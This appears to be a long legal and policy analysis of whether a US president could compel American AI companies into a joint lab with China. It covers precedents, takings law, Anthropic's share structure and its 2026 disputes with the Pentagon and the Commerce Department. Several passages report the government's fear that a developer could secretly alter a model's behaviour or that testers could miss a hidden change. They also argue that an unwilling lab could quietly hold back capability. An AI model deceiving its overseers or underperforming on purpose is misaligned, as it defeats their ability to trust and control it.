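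Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory. The president's power is weakest when the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, because a court can then uphold it only by ruling that Congress has no say in the matter.

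Jackson judged Truman's position to be the weakest kind. Congress had already passed laws for seizing plants that disobeyed government orders, for condemning property and for protecting the general economy, but Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labour emergencies.

The government had argued that Truman could seize the steel mills because he had sent troops abroad who needed the steel. Jackson found it alarming that a president, whose conduct of foreign affairs is largely unchecked, might enlarge his power at home through his own foreign ventures. A president who signed a deal with Beijing and then claimed authority over OpenAI because the deal required it would be making much the same argument.

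### The hostage agreement

In November 1979 Iranians seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. American companies with claims against Iran obtained court orders that set aside some of the frozen property as security. One of them, Dames & Moore, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for site studies for a nuclear power plant.

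On 19 January 1981, the day before Carter left office, the two governments reached an agreement through Algeria. Washington promised to end the lawsuits, cancel the court orders the companies had won, release the assets and send the claims to a new international tribunal. Iran freed the hostages the next day. Dames & Moore then challenged the executive orders that carried out the deal. The government warned the justices that Iran could treat the United States as in breach unless Washington acted by 19 July.

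In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the Supreme Court upheld the orders in time. For the frozen assets, it relied on IEEPA, which lets a president "nullify" or "compel" transfers of property in which a foreign country has an interest, so Carter had acted with Congress's authorization. The opinion described the assets as a "bargaining chip" that creditors could deplete if their claims came first.

No statute authorized a president to suspend the lawsuits themselves. The Supreme Court allowed it because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle Americans' claims against foreign governments, which they had done at least ten times since 1952, and because the companies could still take their claims to the tribunal. The justices stressed that they were deciding as narrowly as they could and that presidents do not have unlimited power to settle claims. They did not decide whether the suspension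 had taken Dames & Moore's property, but said the company could seek compensation in the Court of Claims.

Iran's American creditors could have kept Carter from carrying out his deal with Iran, but the Supreme Court removed that obstacle. Truman lost in a similar emergency because he was seizing Americans' factories by a method Congress had refused to adopt, whereas Carter was returning Iran's own money and settling debts in a way Congress had tolerated for decades.

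### Which case a joint lab resembles

A joint lab would involve several presidential acts, and they do not all stand on the same legal ground.

| Step | What Congress has done | The president's position |
|---|---|---|
| License the export of models and know-how to China | Given the executive power to grant export licences | Strong, unless a statute forbids the particular export |
| End OpenAI's legal claims over copying | Accepted settlements of claims against foreign governments | Fair against a state body, weaker for a private firm such as DeepSeek |
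| Take a company's shares or models | Passed no law for this purpose | Weak |
| Pay for the lab | Kept control of federal spending | None without an appropriation |

Whether the joint lab gets OpenAI's models depends on whether the president can take them, and the steel case is the much closer precedent for that. A president might still invoke IEEPA, as Carter did, but that statute concerns property in which a foreigner has an interest, and OpenAI's models belong to an American company. The president could reply that the agreement itself gives China an interest in them, but a judge would probably find that circular. In 2026 the Court also refused to extend IEEPA to tariffs.

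Congress could also weaken the president's position without meaning to. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" as a response to artificial superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review. If Congress debated such a clause and voted it down, a company's lawyers could cite that vote, just as the steel companies cited the 1947 vote.

Truman kept the steel mills during the litigation because an appeals court suspended the first order against him, and he could return them when he lost. If Chinese researchers received OpenAI's weights before a ruling, Beijing would keep them whatever the justices decided, so OpenAI would ask for an emergency order within hours. Truman's lawyers could argue that the seizure did the mill owners no irreparable harm, but that argument would be hard to make about copied weights. Beijing would therefore want the weights before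 the courts could act, and American judges would have good reason to block the transfer.

### When a treaty is not enough

A president with 67 votes in the Senate could put the joint lab into a treaty. But the companies could ignore the treaty if it were non-self-executing, meaning that American courts would not enforce it without a statute.

The leading case concerns José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. A treaty required the authorities to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they did not. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled that the United States had violated its obligations by not considering whether this failure had harmed his defence. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum ordering the states to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court rejected Medellín's claims by 6–3 in 2008, according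 to Oxford University Press's summary. The majority held that the United States' promise in the United Nations Charter to obey the international court was not enforceable in a Texas court, and that a president could not make it enforceable on his own.

Texas executed Medellín that August. In Putnam's terms this was involuntary defection, because the president tried to keep the promise and a state government stopped him.

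The Supreme Court (2008) looked mainly at a treaty's text to decide whether the president and the Senate meant it to take effect at home automatically. It also considered how the countries that signed the treaty had understood it since. A joint-lab treaty could therefore state that it binds American companies directly. Senators would have to accept that wording, which would give them one more thing to object to, and the treaty would still not provide any money.

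One statute could solve most of these problems if it approved the agreement, authorised the taking and provided the money for it. The president would then have the strongest kind of authority that Jackson described. Passing the statute before the agreement was signed would also strengthen Washington's bargaining position, because Beijing accepts a larger American share when it is more confident that the companies will comply. But Congress would probably not authorise the seizure of an American company for a deal whose terms it had not seen.

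### What the Defense Production Act allows

Advocates of stronger government control of AI often point to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writes that it also lets a president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. On a literal reading, the government could claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

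Presidents have so far used the Act more modestly on AI. According to the Cairo Review, Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. In early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic when the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms.

Congress let the Defense Production Act's seizure powers, which Truman's lawyers had thought too slow, lapse in 1953. An old law on military service still lets a president take over plants that refuse compulsory orders for the armed forces, but a merger with DeepSeek would hardly count as such an order. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require a company to serve it as a customer, but the company keeps its ownership, and a customer cannot normally pass the seller's trade secrets to a competitor. The Act's definition of national defence includes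 some assistance to foreign countries, so a president's lawyers could argue that it covers a joint lab, but Congress had allies in mind.

The Act could do more to keep the other American labs behind the joint lab. For example, an order directing chips away from Anthropic and Google would slow them without the government seizing them, though both companies would probably challenge it in court.

### The price of the whole company

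The government could take an AI company outright if a statute authorized it and the government paid. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts read "public use" broadly. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take private homes for a redevelopment plan, so taking a company for a lab meant to prevent a war would probably qualify. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the clause covers shares, patents and copyrights as well as land.

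Porcaro's first example is a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 per cent for $102 million and still choose the directors. The smaller stake is enough because each share carries the same vote. Many technology companies instead give their founders shares with extra votes, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has moved further from equal voting than most.

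Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how they work together.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
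| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The trust's members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when Porcaro wrote, which gives these prices for the three kinds of seizure:

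| What the government takes | Approximate price | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| All the stock | $1.4 trillion | The whole company |
| 51 per cent of classes A and N | $714 billion | About 25 per cent of the votes and no seat on the board |
| The single F and T shares | Unknown, perhaps far less | The whole board and nearly every shareholder vote |

The middle row differs from the toy example because buying half of Anthropic's ordinary stock would cost more than $700 billion and still leave the founders and the trust in charge.

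The listing went ahead on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company sold shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion. It began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The shares rose as high as $114.99 during the day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which valued the company at roughly $1.7 trillion.

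So the price of seizing all of Anthropic moved by some $300 billion within an afternoon. A court would have to choose a valuation date, and shareholders would argue for one when the price was high. They might also demand the premium buyers usually pay for control. News of a planned merger with a Chinese lab could push the price down. Courts try to leave out changes in value that the government's own project causes, but separating those from an ordinary fall in AI stocks would take years of expert testimony.

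Disputes over compensation do not stop a seizure. Dames & Moore had to let the hostage deal go ahead and seek its money afterwards. In the invented bargain over the American share of a joint lab, suppose compensation costs Washington the equivalent of 10 points. Its minimum rises from 40 to 50, and the agreed share rises from 55 to 60. Beijing thus bears half the cost through worse terms, and each side's gain falls from 15 points to 10. A bill worth more than 30 points would leave nothing to share. Doubts about the president's authority lower the American share instead, because Beijing fears that the models will never arrive.

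### Two shares with no economic rights

Porcaro argues that a government short of money could take only the F and T shares. Neither class has any claim on profits, so the price might be well below $1.4 trillion, though not zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something. Courts generally base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the taker's gain, which favours a low figure.

Two facts would weaken any case brought by other shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors need not put profit first, and it warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. Porcaro still expects people to sue and engineers to leave, and thinks a court might be sceptical of such a novel seizure.

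The argument seems sound if the government wants only to supervise Anthropic, but it is much less convincing if the government wants to deliver the company to a foreign partner. Porcaro observes that minority shareholders could more easily prove an "effective taking" if the government shut the business down than if it ran the business as before. Sharing Anthropic's models and methods with DeepSeek would be closer to a shutdown. If the ordinary shares lost half their value, their owners could claim around $700 billion, and most of the discount would disappear.

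The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, in a dispute over pesticide data that a chemical company had submitted to the government. If the government took a copy of an AI company's weights but not its shares, it would therefore probably owe compensation for the company's losses from disclosure.

If Washington took control of Anthropic, it would also take on the company's obligations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Customers' payments are supposed to cover the commitments. If large customers left a state-run Anthropic, the government would have to find the money or let the company default on its contracts for the computing power that the joint lab needs.

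Seizing only part of the share structure might not give a government control. The F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in its holding company. A government that seized the founders' stakes in that company, but not the share itself, might be left with nothing after three months. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so they might also overrule a government that took only the trust's share.

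### Who could agree, and who could sue

A president who wanted to persuade Anthropic rather than seize it would have few people to win over. Its trust has five seats, one of them empty in October. Lichtenberg lists the members as Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose most of the company's directors. The founders decide almost everything that goes to a shareholder vote, and if most of them cannot agree on how to use the F share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders.

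Those eleven people are the main ratifiers for any voluntary deal, and they are hard to buy. The trustees are supposed to have no stake in the company. The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $23 billion at the first day's closing price, and have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Schelling's buyer needed a third person whom the seller could not reach, and Anthropic's trustees come fairly close to that. Public shareholders can hardly affect a vote, as Anthropic warned in its filing.

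OpenAI's structure is simpler. A nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the stock and appoints the entire board, according to Porcaro. A president would need the support of the nonprofit's directors, whose stated mission is to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. They could defend a joint lab on those grounds if they believed it would end a dangerous race. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated conditions for OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025, would want to know whether the merger respected the nonprofit's purpose, so Beijing would have to consider two state officials who answer to neither the president nor Congress. Seizing the nonprofit's powers might also cost more than seizing Anthropic's F and T shares, because the nonprofit owns a valuable stake as well as the right to choose directors.

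Directors who agreed to a merger would face claims under corporate law. Anthropic describes its duty as balancing its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others whom its conduct affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A board could argue that pooling serves this purpose because it ends the race, while investors could argue that giving a frontier model to an authoritarian government defeats it. Delaware law protects a balancing decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would approve it, so the board would usually win.

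That protection would be weaker for directors whom the government had installed, since investors could argue that they were following the White House's orders rather than balancing competing interests. The listing has also made such suits easier to bring. Shareholders suing an unlisted public benefit corporation must together own at least 2 per cent of its shares, but if the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough, or about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first day's close.

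Investors and companies therefore have several possible complaints, and they would affect a joint lab differently:

- The president had no authority to seize the company. If a court agreed, it could stop the deal.
- The government paid too little. This would raise the cost but leave the deal in place.
- The government took control alone and thereby ruined the other shareholders. This too would mostly end in payment.
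- The directors broke their duties by consenting. A court could suspend a voluntary merger while it considered this claim.

### Public stakes

In 2026 several politicians and executives proposed that the public should own part of the AI industry. None of them was trying to make a deal with China, but a government that already owned shares in an AI company might seem better able to bring that company into a joint lab.

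Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in June that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies. He argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that companies had used writers' and artists' work without permission or payment. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, replied that shares are private property and that taking half of them is still a taking. The steel case requires Congress to authorise a seizure, and even then the Takings Clause requires payment.

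This objection seems right but incomplete. Writers whose work the companies copied may have claims, but the Treasury does not own those claims. If the government paid, the constitutional problem would largely disappear, but half of Anthropic at its target value would cost $700 billion. Congress might instead present the plan as a tax payable in shares, and courts would then have to decide whether it was a tax or a confiscation.

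Donald Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His administration had already taken a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, without a seat on the board.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly floated a smaller transfer, in which leading AI companies would give American sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Anthropic's 5 per cent would be worth $70 billion at the company's target value. Because the companies would volunteer the shares, the Takings Clause would not apply, though some of their investors might object to the dilution.

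None of these proposals would by itself let a president commit an AI company to a joint lab. At Anthropic, half of the ordinary stock carries about a quarter of the votes, and 5 per cent of it carries about 2.5 per cent of the votes. At OpenAI, the nonprofit would still appoint the board, however large the government's stake. Sanders's plan could give the government real control only if the law also overrode the companies' share structures, and Congress would then presumably set rules for how a president could use the shares. The Intel stake gives the government a share of the gains but no power to give the company orders.

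A negotiated stake could come with special rights, however. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. The share lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar veto over AI companies might let Washington forbid Anthropic or Google from training a model that would overtake a joint lab, though it could not force OpenAI to hand its models to the lab. Goldstein and Salib's design needs a way to block such training but does not provide one.

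Public ownership would also change what voters want from a deal. The Cairo Review predicts that American labs will stay private but become more like defence contractors, with security clearances, compulsory reporting and government priority in a crisis. Voters would then have little direct financial interest in whether a lab keeps its secrets. If a public fund owned half of Anthropic and paid dividends, voters would lose money when sharing the company's methods with a Chinese partner made those methods less valuable. They would also share the profits if the joint lab succeeded, but a senator opposed to the merger could point to the losses immediately.

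## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration twice used federal power against Anthropic without taking or buying any of its shares. In February it told the company to drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models, and the company refused. In June it ordered the company to keep its newest models away from foreigners, and the company obeyed the same day. A Chinese negotiator weighing a joint lab would want to know why the results differed.

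### The contract and the two red lines

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes these facts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

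Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model already running on military systems.

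In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

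On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept it. If it refused, he threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

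Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

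### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can replace the president and members of Congress, who decide what the American military may do, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors. Missile manufacturers, for comparison, do not choose the military's targets. If the Pentagon accepted each supplier's terms, a commander using several AI models would have to follow several sets of private rules on top of the law. Statutes and the Constitution already restrict surveillance and killing, and if they are too weak for AI, Congress can strengthen them for every supplier at once.

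Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Michael's objection was more practical: according to his statement in the litigation, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer could hardly wait for a company's approval in the middle of an operation.

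Michael also doubted that the Pentagon could trust Claude. In a memorandum dated 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during fighting. The government backed away from that claim in court because Anthropic has no access to models it has delivered. The government argued instead that Anthropic could build a hidden change into its next model and that Pentagon testers might miss it.

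These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic never contested, but much weaker reasons for forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude in its accounts department. The word "lawful" also protects less than it seems to, because the executive branch interprets the law for itself, often in secret, before any judge does. The Pentagon had worked under these two restrictions for about two years without calling them a danger.

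### Two labels, two courts

The Pentagon issued the supply-chain label under two statutes, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had two cases because the label was issued under two statutes. It filed both on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Main ground |
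|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the 2010-law label | Probable retaliation for public criticism |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Left the 2018-law label in force during the case | One company's losses mattered less than judges managing military supply in wartime |
| 27 August | California | Ruled the directives and the 2010-law label unlawful | Retaliation for speech, no chance to respond beforehand, and no basis in the statute |
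| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 | Upheld the 2018-law label | Enough evidence of a security risk, and no breach of the Constitution |

Lin's August ruling relied heavily on the government's behaviour. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. Days before applying the label, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a more powerful model. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings nobody fully understands, which left distrust as the only objection specific to Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's statements to the press, which the First Amendment protects. She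 also found nothing in the 2010 law that let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April its judges weighed the potential harm to each side and described Anthropic's as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They formed the majority in September, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

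The two courts disagree about whether that fear was reasonable, but their rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest because they cover different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, and she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and from its contractors' work on them.

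On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, but as of December the company had not given up either red line.

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Complying would have required little of the company at first, because Claude was already on military systems and only a contract restricted its use. Few cases for compulsion could be easier, but the government chose to exclude Anthropic instead, probably in part because it had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

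### The order to withdraw Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected customers. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse such as hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company by letter on 12 June to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for all its customers.

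Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, but it is less certain who prompted it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic shareholder, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would neither confirm nor deny the report when a House committee asked him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), and he credited the government's own assessment of the risk. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter, because that kind of letter does not need their approval.

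Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a company to get an export licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Officials had often sent chip exporters private letters imposing this requirement, Just Security notes, but had not sent one covering an AI model before. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.

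In a letter dated 18 June, members of the House asked what authority the department was using and whether it had followed the required public process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic complied without suing, but objected that the reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was narrow and that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statute with a fair and transparent process.

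Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) reported, and its co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick in person. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on that model. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

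### Stopping a company and making it contribute

Anthropic could obey the June order by switching something off, and anyone with an account could check that it had. The February demand, by contrast, would have required it to supply its product for uses it considered dangerous. A joint lab would require still more, because OpenAI's researchers would have to build new models with Chinese colleagues and explain methods they had spent years developing. Nobody outside the company could easily tell whether they were holding back.

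The power to stop a company would help the US government keep other American developers from overtaking the joint lab. The Fable 5 order shows that the government can halt a rival's release within hours, at least until a court intervenes. But the order blocked access to the models and did not restrict their development. By Anthropic's account, its American employees could have kept improving both models. To stop them, the government would need power over training, which export law does not obviously provide.

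Beijing would also notice that the same kind of letter could break up the lab. For two weeks in June, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not legally use models that some of them had presumably helped to build. A president could license Chinese researchers to work at a joint lab and then withdraw the licences in an afternoon, without consulting other departments or Congress. Beijing would want a statute limiting the Commerce Department's discretion over the lab, which would require another vote in both houses of Congress.

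A government that controls a company's releases might be able to trade permission to release for the company's help. Anthropic made its three promises in June as part of such a trade. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward before a release, he replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Washington could in theory block OpenAI's products until OpenAI agreed to join the joint lab.

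Forcing OpenAI to give its secrets to a joint lab would be much harder than what Lutnick did. Anthropic's promises were easy to make and resembled things it was already doing, such as testing Fable 5 with the government before release. In February 2026, Anthropic refused Pentagon terms that it thought contradicted its purpose, even though it expected the full set of bans to cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. OpenAI's whole value depends on its secrets, so a freeze would have to last long enough for the company to lose more than they are worth. A long freeze would give judges time to rule on the Commerce Department's doubtful authority. It would also take OpenAI's models away from American businesses and the government.

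Lin's ruling gives limited protection to a company that refuses the government's terms. She found retaliation because Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked Anthropic's "ideology" and "arrogance", and because the government could not show that the contract dispute alone would have led to the same penalties. If the White House made no such public attacks and punished a company only for declining to sign, the company would find it harder to challenge the penalties on First Amendment grounds, though it could still argue that the government had exceeded its statutory powers.

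### Substitutes and secret reluctance

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. Whether a president could also switch companies in a joint-lab deal depends on what the agreement promises. If it promises OpenAI's models specifically, the president cannot use Google's instead when OpenAI refuses.

In the invented bargain, a 50 per cent chance that the company would comply lowered Beijing's ceiling to an American share of 40, which left no room for a deal. Suppose the agreement let Washington supply any one of three leading labs, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all three refuse is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance of getting at least one is 87.5 per cent. Beijing's ceiling becomes

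70 − 30 × (0.125/0.875) ≈ 66

and a deal is possible again. The real improvement would be smaller, because the labs might well refuse for the same reasons, and because the willing one might not have the best model. Even so, Beijing would probably do better to ask for "a leading American lab" than to name one.

The government's argument against Anthropic is also an argument against forced pooling. Its lawyers told the courts that an unwilling supplier might quietly alter a model in ways that tests might not reveal, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that this fear was reasonable. The Pentagon could test Claude on its own tasks before deploying it, and Anthropic objected to only two uses, whereas Chinese officials would be relying on a company that objected to the whole arrangement, and they would have little idea how good its best work could be. A model that seemed excellent might still be a year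 behind what the same researchers would have built willingly.

### Staff who can leave

Even if OpenAI's directors agreed to a merger, its researchers could refuse to take part. American employees can generally resign at any time, and courts do not order people to keep working for an employer. The Defense Production Act does not let the government draft engineers. Congress could pass a draft law, but it would have to explain to voters why it was conscripting Americans to work alongside a Chinese company, and the conscripts could still show up and contribute nothing.

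Trade-secret law would give Beijing little help if researchers left. It can stop them from taking OpenAI's methods to a competitor, but it does not oblige them to teach those methods to DeepSeek. The joint lab would keep the weights of the last model its American staff had trained, but it would lose the skill needed to train the next one, which was much of what the two governments wanted from pooling.

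The litigation showed that industry researchers do not always side with their employers' commercial interests. OpenAI gained a Pentagon agreement when Anthropic lost one, yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 people who work on AI argued that punishing the company would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Signing a brief is a much smaller step than resigning, so the briefs are weak evidence of how many staff would leave a joint lab. They do suggest that staff at several labs might object together, which would make it harder for Washington to replace one company with another.

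Higher pay would keep some researchers, as Goldstein and Salib expect. It would work less well on people already rich from their shares, and Anthropic's listing in November has produced many of them. Foreign researchers could also go home. Beijing could protect itself by asking for signed contracts from a list of named researchers before it shared DeepSeek's models, but those researchers could still resign a month later.

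## Tariffs and AI chips: courts and Congress in the US–China bargain

In 2025 and 2026 Donald Trump bargained with Beijing mostly over things that needed no AI company's consent. These included tariffs on Chinese goods, which he believed he could raise at will, and permission for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell to Chinese buyers. In the terms of the invented bargain, the tariffs were a threat and the chip sales were a concession. The Supreme Court took away much of the tariff power in February 2026, and members of Congress spent both years trying to restrict the chip sales. We can therefore roughly compare a limit on threats with a limit on concessions.

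### The emergency tariff ruling

Trump based his widest tariffs on IEEPA, the emergency law that Carter had used against Iran. He declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. In April 2025 he raised the trade-deficit tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent and, the next day, to 125 per cent. With the 20 per cent drug tariff, the total on most Chinese goods was 145 per cent.

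On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. Several small businesses and 12 states had sued. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. The tariffs were therefore lawful only if IEEPA's permission to "regulate" imports included taxing them. Roberts wrote that many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which this included taxing it. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in adding that Congress would not hand over so large a power in vague words. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

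IEEPA still lets a president block imports, though Roberts declined to say how far that power goes. On its face, the law would let Trump threaten to ban all Chinese goods but not to add a 10 per cent tariff. Beijing would find the threat of a total ban harder to believe, because American shops and factories would suffer too.

The ruling also matters for a president who wants to rely on old statutes to create a joint lab. It treated the Iranian hostage case as a very narrow precedent. But in dissent, Justice Kavanaugh counted at most three justices who would require especially clear authority from Congress in foreign affairs, so whether other laws must meet that standard remains open.

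### Slower threats

Kavanaugh thought the ruling would not restrict presidents much, because other laws allow similar tariffs. Each of those laws has conditions that IEEPA lacked.

| Law | Main condition | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 122 | At most 15 per cent, for 150 days | A global tariff, announced after the ruling |
| Section 301 | An investigation, consultations and published findings | A duty over forced labour, with another proposed over excess factory capacity |
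| Section 232 | A Commerce Department investigation into national security | Duties on polysilicon, the raw material of solar cells |
| Section 338 | At most 50 per cent | No president had used it before 2026 |

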